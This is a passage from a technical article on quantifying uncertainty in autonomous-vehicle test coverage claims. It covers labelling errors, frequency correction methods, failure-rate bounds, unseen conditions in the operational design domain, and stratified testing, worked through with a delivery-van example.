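Three of the four values match. The example therefore probably compares the suite with itself, judging from the published numbers. If so, the interval measures only how strongly the prior shifts the estimate away from the suite. The factor of 0.366 should be the distance between the suite and the best guess under the prior, but the stated oversampling weights give a distance of only about 0.11. The paper does not explain this difference. Both values are far above 0.0045.

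Even if the suite matched the TOD perfectly, sampling error alone would make an independent sample of 1,600 operational scenes differ from it by about 0.05 on average, more than ten times the top of the published interval. The method misses this variation because it uses only the expected frequencies to calculate the distance. It could include the variation by drawing many sets of frequencies from the posterior distribution and calculating the distance for each.

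Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues acknowledge that the suite and the estimated TOD often come from the same limited data, and that treating them as independent can hide shared biases. They leave this problem, along with correlation between scenes, for future work. The delivery company has both problems. If it used its summer scenes as both the test suite and the estimate of the TOD, the distance between them would be close to zero, although neither contains any winter driving. Independent operational data would avoid this, but the company would need a lot of it. With 144 effective scenes spread over 32 categories, chance alone would produce a distance of about 0.17. If the van's scores ranged over 20 points, the average could then be wrong by up to 3.4 points.

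## How labelling errors distort coverage

The counts so far have assumed that the condition tags are correct. But annotators and tagging software both make mistakes. One wrong tag can make a condition look covered when the vehicle has never met it, or hide a condition that the vehicle has met. (A wrong inside/outside tag does different damage, because it moves the boundary of a derived ODD.)

### Random, systematic and disputed tags

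Random labelling errors, such as a tired annotator clicking "snow" instead of "rain", put scenes into combinations where they do not belong. These errors rarely empty a common combination, but a single one can fill an empty combination, so they tend to raise the number of combinations counted as covered.

A systematic labelling error goes the same way every time. Suppose a list of 189 combinations has three times of day, with 63 combinations each, and the annotators tag every dusk scene as day. Coverage then cannot exceed 126 of 189, or 67%, however much the company records. Somebody would at least notice the shortfall and look for the missing dusk scenes. If the list has only day and night, the coverage figure cannot show whether dusk was recorded at all.

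Labelling software can also make systematic errors. *M4World* (2026), a system that generates driving video, labels the weather and time of day of each training clip from its first frame, although some clips last about a minute. If rain starts after ten seconds, the clip is still labelled dry. A coverage count based on these labels would miss the rain, though they may be good enough for generating video.

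A disputed tag has no correct value until somebody defines the term. If one annotator labels drizzle as rain and another labels it as dry, the company's coverage of rain depends on who did the labelling. *VLM-CASE* (2026) gives written rules to a vision-language model, which answers questions about images in text. One rule is that a wet road without falling rain counts as clear weather. But the only weather values are clear, heavy rain and dense fog, so it is still unclear how to label drizzle.

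Using several annotators exposes disputes. For *WaymoQA* (2025), a set of questions about driving scenes, at least three people annotated each scene and repeated the work if a standard measure of agreement fell below 0.7. This also catches slips, but three people with the same habit will agree on the wrong tag. *Soiling detection for Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2025) instead used a single expert, to avoid differences of opinion, when cleaning a dataset of dirty camera lenses after an inspection found inconsistent labels in about 1,375 images. The cleaned labels are consistent but include any habits the expert has.

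Some disputes cannot be settled from the image alone. Halin and Piérard (2024) show two simulated images that look almost identical, although one has a cloudless sky with fog at 50% and the other has full cloud with fog at 12.5%. To tell them apart, the company would need another source, such as a weather station.

### Why most tags of a rare condition can be wrong

Two rates describe how well an annotator or a program tags a condition. The detection rate is the share of scenes with the condition that get the tag, and the false-tag rate is the share of scenes without it that get the tag anyway. Tagged scenes come from both groups, so:

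observed frequency = true frequency × detection rate + (1 − true frequency) × false-tag rate

Suppose snow is present in 0.1% of scenes, and labelling correctly tags 95% of those scenes but also wrongly tags 1% of scenes without snow. Correct tags then make up 0.095% of all scenes and false tags 0.999%, so about 1.1% of scenes are tagged as snow. Roughly nine in ten of these contain none, because scenes without snow are 999 times as common as scenes with it.

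The delivery company recorded its 3,000 scenes between April and September, so they may well contain no snow. At the same false-tag rate, about 30 of them would still carry the snow tag, and the company would count snow as covered. If the van handled all 30 correctly and the company treated them as independent, it could claim to have met its standard of 29 scenes without a failure, even though the evidence came from summer roads.

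A snow tag on data recorded in July is almost certainly false, and checking the date would reveal the mistake. Comparing tags with the date, the map and weather records takes little effort and catches many impossible tags, but it won't help when the tagged conditions could plausibly have occurred.

### Ten tags on every scene

A scene is assigned to the right combination only if all its tags are correct. If each of ten tags is correct 98% of the time and errors are independent, all ten are correct in about 82% of scenes (0.98¹⁰). About 550 of the company's 3,000 scenes would then be assigned to the wrong combination.

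Many of these scenes will land in other common combinations and do little harm to the count. Others will create rare combinations that never occurred. Suppose one in twenty of the 550 is now the only scene in its combination. These scenes would account for about 27 of the company's 45 single sightings. Without them, the Good–Turing estimate of the unseen share would fall from 1.5% to 0.6%. (This ignores real single sightings that the same errors have hidden.)

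Labelling errors that create false combinations raise both the apparent coverage and the estimated unseen share. Errors that merge combinations lower the estimated unseen share. If annotators tag dusk as day, a dusk combination seen once is counted under a daytime combination with hundreds of scenes, and the estimate falls although the vehicle has encountered nothing new.

Errors are rarely independent. A dark, blurred image makes several tags harder to assign, so the errors concentrate in fewer scenes and more than 82% of scenes may be entirely correct. The mislabelled scenes are then mostly the difficult ones, which matter most for safety.

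### Measured error rates

*BDD100K* (2018), a large driving dataset, gave each image one of six weather tags and one of six scene tags. A classifier reproduced those tags with an average accuracy of only about 50 to 60%.

Vision-language models are more accurate in some conditions than in others. Yoo, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Driving Research Requires a Community-Driven Data Paradigm*, tested three of them on 800 frames from Seeing Through Fog, a northern European dataset with a weather annotation for each frame. The table gives the accuracy of Qwen3-VL-8B, with 100 frames in each cell. An answer of "fog" counted as correct for both kinds of fog.

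| Annotated weather | Day | Night |
|---|---|---|
| Snow | 89% | 90% |
| Dense fog | 96% | 65% |
| Light fog | 56% | 9% |
| Clear | 75% | 21% |

The other two models recognised light fog at night in only 4% and 5% of frames. A company that relied on any of these models could record many foggy nights and conclude that it had almost none.

The model also tagged 53 of the 200 clear frames as snow. In 47 of these it also reported a snow-covered road, so it may have counted snow on the ground as "snow" where the annotators did not. Counting all 53 as errors gives a false-tag rate of 26.5%. Counting only the other 6 gives 3%, which is still three times the rate in the snow example. All three models are fairly small, and larger or newer ones may do better.

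In *Operating Within the Operational Design Domain*, Ünal, Dierend and colleagues (2026) tested four larger models on 232 ODD concepts with ten images each. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, detected the labelled concept in 73% of images. For weather, detection ranged from 32% to 77% across the four models. The researchers had chosen images that showed each concept clearly, mostly in daylight, so ordinary recordings would probably be harder for the models. Each image had only one label, even if it showed several concepts, so the test could not measure false tags.

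In a separate test on street images from the Mapillary Vistas dataset, 18% to 54% of the models' detections were false. These were detections of common fixed objects, so they provide little evidence about errors in labelling weather. The wording of the prompt also mattered a great deal. GPT-4o detected 40% of the concepts when given a plain list and 73% when given detailed instructions for reasoning in each category. Asking it to re-evaluate its first answers lowered the figure to 36%, so having the same model check its own labels is a poor substitute for a human check.

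*Specifying Operational Design Domain in Autonomous Driving for Comprehensive Data Evaluation* (Barzamini, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) reports much higher figures for FODSE, a partly automated method that turns vague ODD terms into precise specifications and then looks for them in a dataset. Its accuracy on two common driving datasets reached up to 96.8% for types of lane marking and 97.8% for road users. The abstract does not state who supplied the reference labels. Accuracy also combines misses and false tags in one number, which can be misleading for rare conditions. If 0.1% of the data shows snow, a program that never tags snow is 99.9% accurate.

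In *SCOUT*, Yildiz, Thornton and colleagues (2025) studied 68 kinds of traffic conflict, such as another vehicle turning across the car's path. They trained a vision-language model on 8,000 labelled scenes and used it to label 80,000 more. They then trained a small model, SCOUT, to reproduce those labels from sensor features the vehicle already computes. On 2,000 test scenes, the vision-language model's F1 score, which accounts for both missed and false labels, was 0.84, and SCOUT's was 0.80. SCOUT took about 7 seconds per scene, compared with 69 for the vision-language model and at least ten minutes for a person.

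Yildiz and colleagues explain that most of the ground truth for these scores came from an automated annotator designed by experts, although they call it human-labelled. The scores therefore mainly measure how well the two models reproduce the annotator's output, including its mistakes.

Two of the published figures are also hard to reconcile. The large model agreed with 84.5% of individual labels and matched all 68 labels in 76.2% of scenes. If both figures cover the same labels, the scenes that did not fully match have an average of about 44 wrong labels each. It seems more likely that the agreement rate covers only some of the labels.

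### Correcting a frequency with hand-checked scenes

If the company knows the detection and false-tag rates, it can solve the earlier equation for the true frequency:

true frequency = (observed frequency − false-tag rate) / (detection rate − false-tag rate)

This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which epidemiologists developed for imperfect medical tests. In the snow example, (1.094 − 1)/(95 − 1) gives back 0.1%. The company can estimate both rates by having people check a random subsample of the scenes, but those estimates add uncertainty of their own. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, give the variance:

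variance = [q(1 − q)/n + d(1 − d)p²/m₁ + f(1 − f)(1 − p)²/m₀] / (d − f)²

Here *q* is the observed frequency in *n* machine-tagged scenes, *p* is the corrected frequency, *d* is the detection rate and *f* is the false-tag rate. People have checked *m₁* scenes with the condition and *m₀* without it. The divisor is less than one, so dividing by it increases the variance. It approaches zero as the tagger's performance approaches random guessing.

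Edwards and colleagues apply the formula to a survey in which 12 of 225 people tested positive for HIV. The correction lowers the estimate from 5.3% to 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. By their formula, about four-fifths of the corrected estimate's variance comes from measuring the test's false-positive rate in only 32 people without HIV.

The correction fails for very rare conditions. If snow appears in 0.1% of all scenes and the company checks 300 at random, there is a 74% chance that the subsample contains no snow, in which case the company cannot estimate the detection rate. Even if it knew that rate, the standard error of the corrected frequency would be about 0.6 percentage points, six times the true frequency. If the subsample contained four false tags instead of the expected three, the estimated false-tag rate would exceed the observed frequency, and the corrected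 frequency would be negative.

A simpler approach is to check every scene that carries the rare tag. At an observed frequency of 1.1%, about 33 of the 3,000 scenes are tagged snow, and a person can remove the false ones in minutes. This doesn't find snow scenes that the software missed, but it does settle whether snow is covered. A corrected frequency can't settle that because it doesn't identify which scenes are mistagged. The company could confirm all 180 recorded combinations by finding one correctly tagged scene in each.

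The correction also assumes that the error rates in the checked scenes apply to the rest. Qwen3-VL-8B recognised clear weather in 75% of frames by day and 21% by night, so rates measured by day would be badly wrong at night. The company should estimate them separately for day and night. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) makes the same assumption when it applies the Rogan–Gladen formula to a language model's judgements of whether pairs of review comments are similar. It applies error rates from 164 checked pairs to 65,704 others, some of a kind that the checked set did not include. It calculates confidence intervals by resampling whole papers, because comments on one paper are related. Scenes from one drive are also related, so the company could resample whole drives.

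### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference is a newer way to combine many machine tags with a few human ones. The company calculates the machine-tagged frequency in the unchecked scenes, then subtracts the machine's average over-tagging in the checked ones. The method does not estimate the detection and false-tag rates separately. For example, if the software tags 33 of the 300 checked scenes as rain and people tag 30, the software over-tags by one percentage point. If it tags 10.4% of the unchecked scenes as rain, the estimated frequency of rain is 9.4%.

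A tuned version multiplies the machine tags by a weight λ:

estimate = human frequency in checked scenes + λ × (machine frequency in unchecked scenes − machine frequency in checked scenes)

With λ = 1 this is the basic method, and with λ = 0 it ignores the machine's tags. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) explains that the estimate is unbiased for any fixed λ, even if the machine's tags are biased. λ affects only the variance, so the company can give a poor tagger less influence.

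Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that in large samples the basic method has a smaller variance than Rogan–Gladen unless the tagger is perfect. The table applies their formulas to rain with a true frequency of 10%, using 300 randomly chosen hand-checked scenes and 2,700 with machine tags only. The calculation treats scenes as independent, so the company's real errors would be larger.

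| Method | Standard error with 95% detection and 1% false tags | Standard error with 60% detection and 20% false tags |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-checked scenes only | 1.73 points | 1.73 points |
| Rogan–Gladen | 0.95 points | 6.26 points |
| Prediction-powered, basic | 0.90 points | 2.71 points |
| Prediction-powered, best λ | 0.83 points | 1.67 points |

All three combined methods roughly halve the error when the tagger is good. With a poor tagger, Rogan–Gladen and the basic method do worse than ignoring the tagger altogether, and even the best weight barely reduces the error.

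Using machine tags without correction is even worse. Chen and colleagues tested this on human preferences between chatbot answers, using language models as judges. In some comparisons, the uncorrected 90% confidence intervals never contained the true value in 1,000 random splits of the data. The tuned method's intervals contained it about 90% of the time and were roughly a third as wide as Rogan–Gladen's.

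Prediction-powered inference still needs a random subsample, and it does not solve the problem of estimating very rare conditions. For snow at a frequency of 0.1%, the basic method also has a standard error of about 0.6 percentage points. Before hiring annotators, the company could use the formulas in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) to calculate how many hand-checked labels it needs.

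### Tracing scenes to entries in the domain

When a check finds a wrong tag, the company needs to know which parts of its coverage claim relied on it. In *Bidirectional Traceability between Datasets and ODDs* (2026), Rabe proposes a way to record this. Rabe represents the ODD as a set of scenarios, each combining the motion of the vehicle, the motion of others and the surroundings. A support function links every scenario to the data points that show it. Developers can then check whether each scenario has any data, whether it has enough, and whether the data are distributed without bias.

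This would help with two of the problems above. If a person corrects a false snow tag, the links show which scenarios lose a supporting scene. Writing the conditions as measurable limits, such as at least 500 lux of light, would also settle some disputes over words like "dusk". However, an incorrect tag or measurement would still produce a false link. Rabe has not yet carried out the planned evaluation on established driving datasets.

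The proposal also includes removing data points that the ODD does not require, which saves computation but can make labelling errors more harmful. If each scene has an independent 18% chance of being in the wrong combination, the chance that five supporting scenes are all wrong is about 1 in 5,000. If the company keeps only one of them, the chance that it is wrong is almost 1 in 5. The company should check tags by hand before deleting the spare scenes.

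## How the errors combine in a coverage claim

The delivery company wants to conclude from its tests that the van is safe in the town. Its argument has three premises:

1. The ODD describes the conditions the van will meet.
2. The tests cover the ODD.
3. The van passed the tests.

| Premise | Errors that can make it false | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The ODD describes the TOD | Sampling bias, sampling error, boundary errors, missing parameters | The recordings contain no winter, and nobody listed low sun |
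| The tests cover the ODD | Wrong condition tags, a badly chosen list of combinations | False snow tags make snow count as covered |
| The van passed the tests | Wrong task labels, near-identical scenes, wrong proportions | The reference labels omit a pedestrian whom the van also missed |

The conclusion does not follow even if all three premises are true, because one pass in each combination is weak evidence of performance. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, 2025) points out that the remaining risk is unknown even at 100% coverage. *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* (Burton and Herd) uses the term "assurance gap" for the unknown difference between the failure rate a developer estimates and the rate in operation. To close this gap, the company needs an upper limit on the failure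 rate in operation.

### Adding the unseen share

Every failure happens either in a combination of conditions that the company has recorded or in one that it has not:

P(failure) = P(failure in a seen combination) + P(failure in an unseen combination)

The van cannot fail in an unseen combination more often than it meets one, so the last term is at most the unseen share:

P(failure) ≤ P(failure in a seen combination) + unseen share

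Suppose the company limits the first term by testing the van in a further 3,000 independent scenes, and the van never fails. The scenes are drawn from the 180 recorded combinations in proportion to how often each occurs in operation. For the second term, the company puts cameras on its human-driven vans and finds unfamiliar combinations in 15 of 1,000 new scenes. This puts an upper limit of about 2.5% on the unseen share.

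Either limit could be wrong. To be 95% confident in their sum, the company can split the 5% error allowance equally and calculate each limit at 97.5% confidence. For the tests, solving (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰⁰ = 0.025 gives a limit of 0.12%. The two limits add up to about 2.6%, and the chance that at least one is wrong is at most 5%, whether or not the two samples are related.

The true limit on the failure rate for the town is 26 times higher than the 0.1% obtained by applying the rule of three to the 3,000 tests. The 0.1% limit is correct only for the recorded combinations.

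The 0.1% would also be correct for the town if the 3,000 test scenes were a random sample of all driving there, because unfamiliar conditions would then appear in the tests as often as in operation. But the company has only one van, which would have to make about 3,000 separate drives, some of them in conditions nobody has checked. Each major software change would require new drives. The unseen share is much easier to measure because measuring it requires only cameras on ordinary vans, and new software does not change the share.

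The table shows what the company would gain from more data of each kind.

| Tests without failure | Unfamiliar fresh scenes | Limit for seen combinations | Limit for unseen share | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 15 of 1,000 | 0.12% | 2.5% | 2.6% |
| 30,000 | 15 of 1,000 | 0.01% | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| 3,000 | 150 of 10,000 | 0.12% | 1.8% | 1.9% |
| 3,000, from a longer list | 3 of 1,000 | 0.12% | 0.9% | 1.0% |

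Running ten times as many tests in known conditions hardly changes the total. Even unlimited testing could not lower it below about 2.3%, the limit on the unseen share if that share receives the whole error allowance. In the last row, the company adds new combinations to its list, tests the van in them and then checks the longer list against another fresh sample. This lowers the total much more because it reduces the unseen share itself.

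The other errors affect the total through the same two terms. If the fresh scenes come from a full year and 80 of them are unfamiliar, the total rises to about 10%. If annotators recognise only four in five unfamiliar scenes, the company has to divide its limit on the unseen share by 0.8, and the total becomes 3.2%.

### Deciding when to stop testing

A run of 3,000 scenes without a failure is the shortest test that can show a failure rate below 0.1% with 95% confidence. Even a van that fails in 0.05% of scenes, half the permitted rate, would pass this test only 22% of the time.

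Wiesbrock gives end-of-test criteria that allow some failures. The tester chooses the highest acceptable failure rate *p₀* and a lower rate *p*, often half of *p₀*, at which the system ought to pass. The required number of tests is

n ≥ (z₁₋α √(p(1 − p)) + z₁₋β √(p₀(1 − p₀)))² / (p₀ − p)²

Here α is the chance of rejecting a system whose failure rate is *p*, β is the chance of accepting one whose rate is *p₀*, and the *z* values are quantiles of the normal distribution. With *p₀* = 0.1%, *p* = 0.05%, α = 20% and β = 5%, the company needs about 20,000 scenes and can allow up to 12 failures.

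α and β are easy to swap by mistake. In this formula, β is the probability of passing a van at the limit of 0.1%, which is the error that can hurt people. Researchers commonly set α to 5% and β to 20%. Here that would reduce the requirement to about 16,000 scenes, but a van at the limit would pass one time in five.

Wiesbrock also gives a simpler criterion based on the measured failure rate. A measured rate is not enough without a margin of error. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) gives the example of an estimate of 0.003, which does not by itself tell a tester how confidently to conclude that the true rate exceeds 0.001. Wiesbrock's simpler criterion therefore requires enough tests to bring the margin down to a chosen size *d*:

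n ≥ (z₁₋α/₂ / d)² × measured failure rate

The system passes if its measured rate is below *p₀* − *d*. This test relies on the normal approximation, which is unreliable when failures are few. Six failures in 12,005 scenes give an approximate 95% interval of 0.01% to 0.09%, which would pass, but the exact interval extends to 0.11%, so the system would fail. If there are no failures, the sample-size formula gives zero as the number of tests needed, so the company should use the rule of three instead.

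Both criteria assume that the tester draws the scenes from a correct model of the domain. If the model omits 2.5% of the driving, a van that passes at 0.1% could still fail in 2.6% of scenes. If only the proportions are wrong, the error can be as large as the total variation distance between the model's distribution and the true one. Wiesbrock recommends agreeing on the model with future users before testing and showing them simple simulations of the scenes it generates. Users might well notice that level crossings are missing, but they are unlikely to be able to tell from a few examples whether a condition makes up 1% or 2% of the domain.

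### When a rare condition fails often

Suppose the van fails in 0.05% of ordinary scenes but in 20% of scenes with wet leaves on the road. If wet leaves make up 1% of driving, the overall failure rate is

0.99 × 0.05% + 0.01 × 20% = 0.25%

Wet leaves then cause four-fifths of all failures. The company saw them in 5 of 500 independent scenes, which gives a 95% interval for their frequency of 0.3% to 2.3%. The overall failure rate could therefore be anywhere from 0.11% to 0.51%, even though the example treats the failure rates with and without wet leaves as known exactly. To narrow this range, the company needs more observations of ordinary driving, not more tests on wet leaves. Halving the uncertainty would take about four times as many independent scenes.

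Bishop and Povyakalo (2017), in *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand*, study what a tester can claim when conditions occur in different proportions in testing and in operation. If no test fails, a simple upper limit on the probability of failure is about three times the largest value of *w_i*/*n_i*, where *w_i* is the share of condition *i* in operation and *n_i* is the number of tests in it. If 30 of the company's 3,000 tests have wet leaves and the true share is 1%, every ratio is 1/3,000 and the limit is the usual 0.1%. If the true share is 2%, the limit doubles to 0.2%. The limit depends on the most under-tested condition, however many tests the others have. If a condition has no tests, the only limit on its failure rate is 100%, so its whole share counts as possible failure, as in the inequality for unseen combinations.

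### Reliability methods based on an operational profile

In software engineering, an operational profile is the probability distribution of the inputs a system receives in use. Zhao and colleagues describe an ODD as an operational profile without the probabilities. With the probabilities, a tester can calculate the overall failure rate by multiplying each condition's frequency by its failure rate and adding the results, as in the wet-leaves example.

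Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, carry the uncertainty in both factors into the final bound. Their simplest example is a classifier for points in a square, which they divide into 62,500 small cells. For each cell *i*, they estimate its share of operation, Op_i, by placing kernels on the recorded points. They estimate the classifier's error rate there, λ_i, by testing it on random points. The overall error rate λ then has the following mean and variance:

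E[λ] = Σ E[λ_i] E[Op_i]

V[λ] = Σ (E[λ_i]² V[Op_i] + E[Op_i]² V[λ_i] + V[λ_i] V[Op_i])

The upper limit is E[λ] + *z*√V[λ]. The first term of the variance is large where the classifier often fails and the frequency is uncertain, as with wet leaves.

This is the right structure for a coverage claim, but several of its assumptions are hard to accept for the delivery company. Dong and colleagues assume that the recorded data follow the operational profile, though they acknowledge that developers often balance their training data instead. They also treat the cells' frequencies as independent. In their example the kernels are 50 times as wide as a cell, so the estimates for neighbouring cells rise and fall together. If the company divided wet leaves into 100 equal cells whose estimates were perfectly correlated, the formula would understate that part of the standard error by a factor of ten.

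Cells without data are a bigger problem because nobody knows the correct answer there. Dong and colleagues treat the classifier's own most frequent answer as the correct one, so a classifier that is consistently wrong in an empty cell gets a perfect score for it. For images, they test only around recorded examples and treat the uncertainty in the frequencies as negligible, so the bound no longer includes the two uncertainties that matter most to a company with one prototype.

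Conservative Bayesian inference is designed to use prior knowledge without overstating it. Ordinary Bayesian methods require a complete probability distribution for the failure rate before testing, whereas the conservative version requires only the beliefs an assessor can justify and then uses the least favourable distribution that fits them.

Suppose that, before testing, experience with earlier vans justifies a 50% chance that the failure rate is at most 0.01%. In the worst case, half the probability lies exactly at 0.01% and the other half just above 0.1%. A van with the lower rate would pass 3,000 scenes without a failure 74% of the time, and one with the higher rate 5% of the time. After a run without failures, the company can be 0.74/(0.74 + 0.05), or about 94%, confident that the rate is at most 0.1%. If the justified chance before testing were 80%, its confidence would rise to 98%.

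Several papers extend the method. In *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, Salako and Zhao (2022) derive limits for failure-free tests that allow for doubt about whether the tests are independent. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) considers the probability that software will handle its next *m* demands correctly, given its past successes and failures.

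*The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) is the most recent extension and covers records that lack detail. In its example, a safety monitor makes 50,000 decisions, with two false alarms and two missed dangers. A coarse record would show only that there were four failures, not which type each was. Salako and Muhammad find that claims based on such records can be dangerously optimistic even when an assessor tries to use the records conservatively.

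Their example also shows how hard it can be to decide whether a system passed. If the monitor makes a vehicle brake and nothing happens, somebody has to work out what would have happened without braking. Salako and Muhammad do not model errors in that judgement. They also assume a stable operational profile within one narrow set of conditions, such as dry urban junctions by day at 10 to 15 metres per second. The company would need to combine such results across its whole domain, using the frequency of each set of conditions, which may change. Zhao and colleagues list estimating a profile that changes, for example because of new roads and roadworks, as an open problem. In the keynote talk *Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles*, Popov (2026) outlines a Bayesian approach with several variables that takes the ODD into account.

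### From one image to a whole operation

A failure rate per scene or per image is useful only if the company knows what it means for the whole vehicle. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) makes this connection for an aircraft system that warns pilots when they taxi towards a "no entry" sign. The safety assessment allows the detector to miss a sign in at most 2 of 10,000 taxi operations. The system takes 12 images as the aircraft approaches a sign and must detect the sign in at least six to confirm it, so a failure requires at least seven misses.

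If each image has an independent miss probability *p*, the number of misses follows a binomial distribution, and the probability of seven or more reaches 2 in 10,000 at *p* = 0.124. Pai sets the requirement at *p* = 0.1, which gives a failure probability of about 1 in 20,000. A neural network that misses one image in ten can therefore meet a much stricter target for the whole system.

Pai calculates that a tester needs at least 26,393 independent images from a representative distribution to measure the miss rate to within 1.2 percentage points, with at most a 0.1% chance of a larger error. The 1.2-point margin is half the difference between 0.124 and 0.1.

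However, successive images of one sign are not independent. Pai acknowledges this and uses the binomial model only to set the requirements, not to verify them. Suppose the detector misses the sign in 9.5% of images in ordinary conditions but 50% in fog, and fog affects 1% of approaches. Its average miss rate is 9.9%, which meets the requirement. But in fog it fails to confirm 39% of signs, so the overall failure rate is about 0.39%, almost 20 times the safety objective. A tester could check the objective directly by running about 15,000 independent approaches without a failure, but these would also need to include the right proportion of fog. Pai therefore calls for a validated ODD and a careful description of how often its inputs occur.

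The safety objective also limits how much of the domain can remain unseen. If the developer has no evidence about unseen conditions, those conditions must make up less than 0.02% of the domain. An unseen share of 2.5% would be 125 times that limit.

### Whether to count every unseen condition as a failure

The inequality assumes the worst about unseen conditions, which a developer could reasonably call far too pessimistic. A van that handles rain by day and dry roads by night will probably handle many rainy nights. The worst-case assumption also gives a good van and a bad one the same 2.5 points for unseen conditions, so it does not help the company choose between two versions of its software.

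The company can replace the assumption with a limit *g* on the failure rate in unseen conditions:

P(failure) ≤ P(failure in a seen combination) + g × unseen share

With *g* = 10%, the total falls from 2.6% to about 0.4%. But the company needs evidence for the 10%. It cannot simply use the failure rate from its tests, because its safety drivers avoided bad weather and the unseen conditions may be harder than the recorded ones.

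If the company replays the 15 unfamiliar scenes and the van handles all of them, *g* is at most 24% when the 5% error allowance is split three ways. The total limit is then about 0.75%. If the company replays all 1,000 fresh scenes and the van handles every one, the rule of three lowers the limit to 0.3% for seen and unseen conditions together. Both limits depend on how realistic the replay is, since other road users in a recording cannot react to the van.

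The pessimistic figure is therefore a sensible starting point, and the company can lower it with fairly little evidence. Without that evidence, a lower figure is a guess about the conditions the company knows least about.

### What an honest claim reports

An honest claim for the company's van might state that, with 95% confidence, the current software fails in at most 2.6% of scenes in this town between April and September. It would add that up to 2.5 percentage points of this come from conditions the company has never recorded. A reader also needs the following information to judge the claim:

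- whether the figure applies to the ODD or the TOD, and for which place, months and software version
- the list of conditions, and the reason for each combination the company removed as impossible
- how the company chose the test scenes, how many were independent and how many the van failed
- how the company judged a pass, and how often its annotators and software assign wrong tags
- where the condition frequencies came from and how uncertain they are

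The claim should also state its assumptions, because the 95% does not include doubt about them. *A Formalism for Conservative Claims about Dependability* gives two for an argument from failure-free tests. The tester must recognise every failure without reporting false ones, and must select each test case with the same probability as in operation. If the company thinks there is a 10% chance that such an assumption is wrong, its confidence in the 2.6% limit may be only 0.9 × 95%, or about 86%. More tests could raise this to almost 90%, but raising it further would require evidence for the assumptions.

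## Supplementary testing

Further tests can supply some of the evidence the delivery company lacks, but each kind of test reduces only certain errors.

| Supplementary test | What it reduces | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| More prototypes, towns and seasons | Sampling bias, and doubt about how vehicles differ | Conditions that every safety driver avoids or nobody tags |
| Fresh random scenes | Doubt about the unseen share and about how common each condition is | Doubt about performance in rare conditions |
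| Deliberate collection in rare conditions | Doubt about performance there | Doubt about how often those conditions occur |
| Tests on both sides of the boundary | False inclusion and false exclusion | Unsafe pockets far from the boundary |
| Simulation | Lack of tests in combinations too rare or dangerous to record | Differences between the simulator and the road |

### More vehicles, places and seasons

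A second prototype lets the company estimate how much its vehicles differ, but only very roughly. With two prototypes, the 95% interval for the standard deviation between vehicles runs from about half the measured value to 32 times that value. With five prototypes it runs from 0.6 to 2.9 times, and with ten from 0.7 to 1.8 times. (These figures assume normally distributed differences and enough scenes per vehicle to make other errors negligible.)

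The company should also rotate its vehicles. If one prototype records a coastal town in January and the other an inland town in July, a five-point gap in their detection rates could come from the vehicle, the town or the season. If both vehicles record in both seasons and swap towns in between, the company can separate the three effects, provided they are additive.

EASA's guidance on machine learning lists collection from a single source among the causes of data errors. It also mentions the bias that arises when developers use one camera for design and another in operation. Adding prototypes with the same cameras will not reveal a film of diesel that those cameras cannot detect. Seasons take the longest to add, because a year of recording covers only one winter, which may have been mild.

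### Random scenes and targeted scenes

Fresh random scenes can be used to estimate the unseen share, as in the earlier calculation with 1,000 new scenes. They are an inefficient way to learn about performance in rare conditions. If wet leaves make up 1% of driving, the company needs about 2,900 random scenes to get the 29 that its standard requires. It could collect those 29 much faster by sending the van out on damp November mornings. But because the company chose those mornings, the scenes can't be used to estimate how common wet leaves are.

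### Stratified testing

Stratified testing combines both kinds of evidence. The company tests each condition separately, then weights each result by that condition's share of operation:

estimated failure rate = Σ w_i f_i

variance = Σ w_i² p_i(1 − p_i) / n_i

Here *w_i* is the share of condition *i* in operation, *f_i* is its measured failure rate, *p_i* is its true failure rate and *n_i* is the number of independent tests in it.

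In the earlier example, the van fails in 0.05% of ordinary scenes and 20% of scenes with wet leaves, for an overall rate of 0.25%. The table shows the standard error of that overall rate for different ways of dividing 3,000 tests.

| Division of the tests | Ordinary | Wet leaves | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion to operation | 2,970 | 30 | 0.084 points |
| Best division | 2,541 | 459 | 0.048 points |
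| Equal | 1,500 | 1,500 | 0.058 points |
| Mostly wet leaves | 300 | 2,700 | 0.128 points |

Oversampling wet leaves helps because most of the uncertainty comes from them. The standard error of the failure rate on wet leaves is 7.3 percentage points with 30 tests and 1.9 with 459. Proportional testing would need about 9,200 tests to match the best division. The last row shows that the company can oversample too heavily, because 300 tests are too few to measure a rare failure in the conditions that make up 99% of driving.

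The best division makes each *n_i* proportional to *w_i*√(*p_i*(1 − *p_i*)). The company does not know the failure rates in advance, so it would start with a small pilot or a cautious guess. If no test fails, the formula gives a variance of zero, so the company has to use an upper limit instead. Under the limit from Bishop and Povyakalo, moving from proportional testing to the best division raises the upper limit on the failure rate only slightly, from 0.10% to 0.12%, and gives much better evidence about wet leaves.

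Stratified testing does not reduce errors in the weights, however many tests are run. The share of wet leaves, estimated from the earlier sample of 500 scenes, has a standard error of 0.45 percentage points. This adds an error of about 0.09 percentage points to the overall rate, nearly twice the error from the tests.

### Looking for gaps that matter

A company with a limited budget needs to decide which gaps to fill first. Sahu and Carlan (2024), in *Towards Defect-based Testing for Safety-critical ML Components*, borrow an idea from software testing, where a good test is one that can reveal a defect. Their process has four steps:

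1. Choose a measure of data quality, such as *k*-way coverage, and identify the kind of defect it can reveal.
2. Apply it to the test set, and collect new data if the result misses the target.
3. Run the network on the new data. A fall in performance indicates that the data have exposed a weakness.
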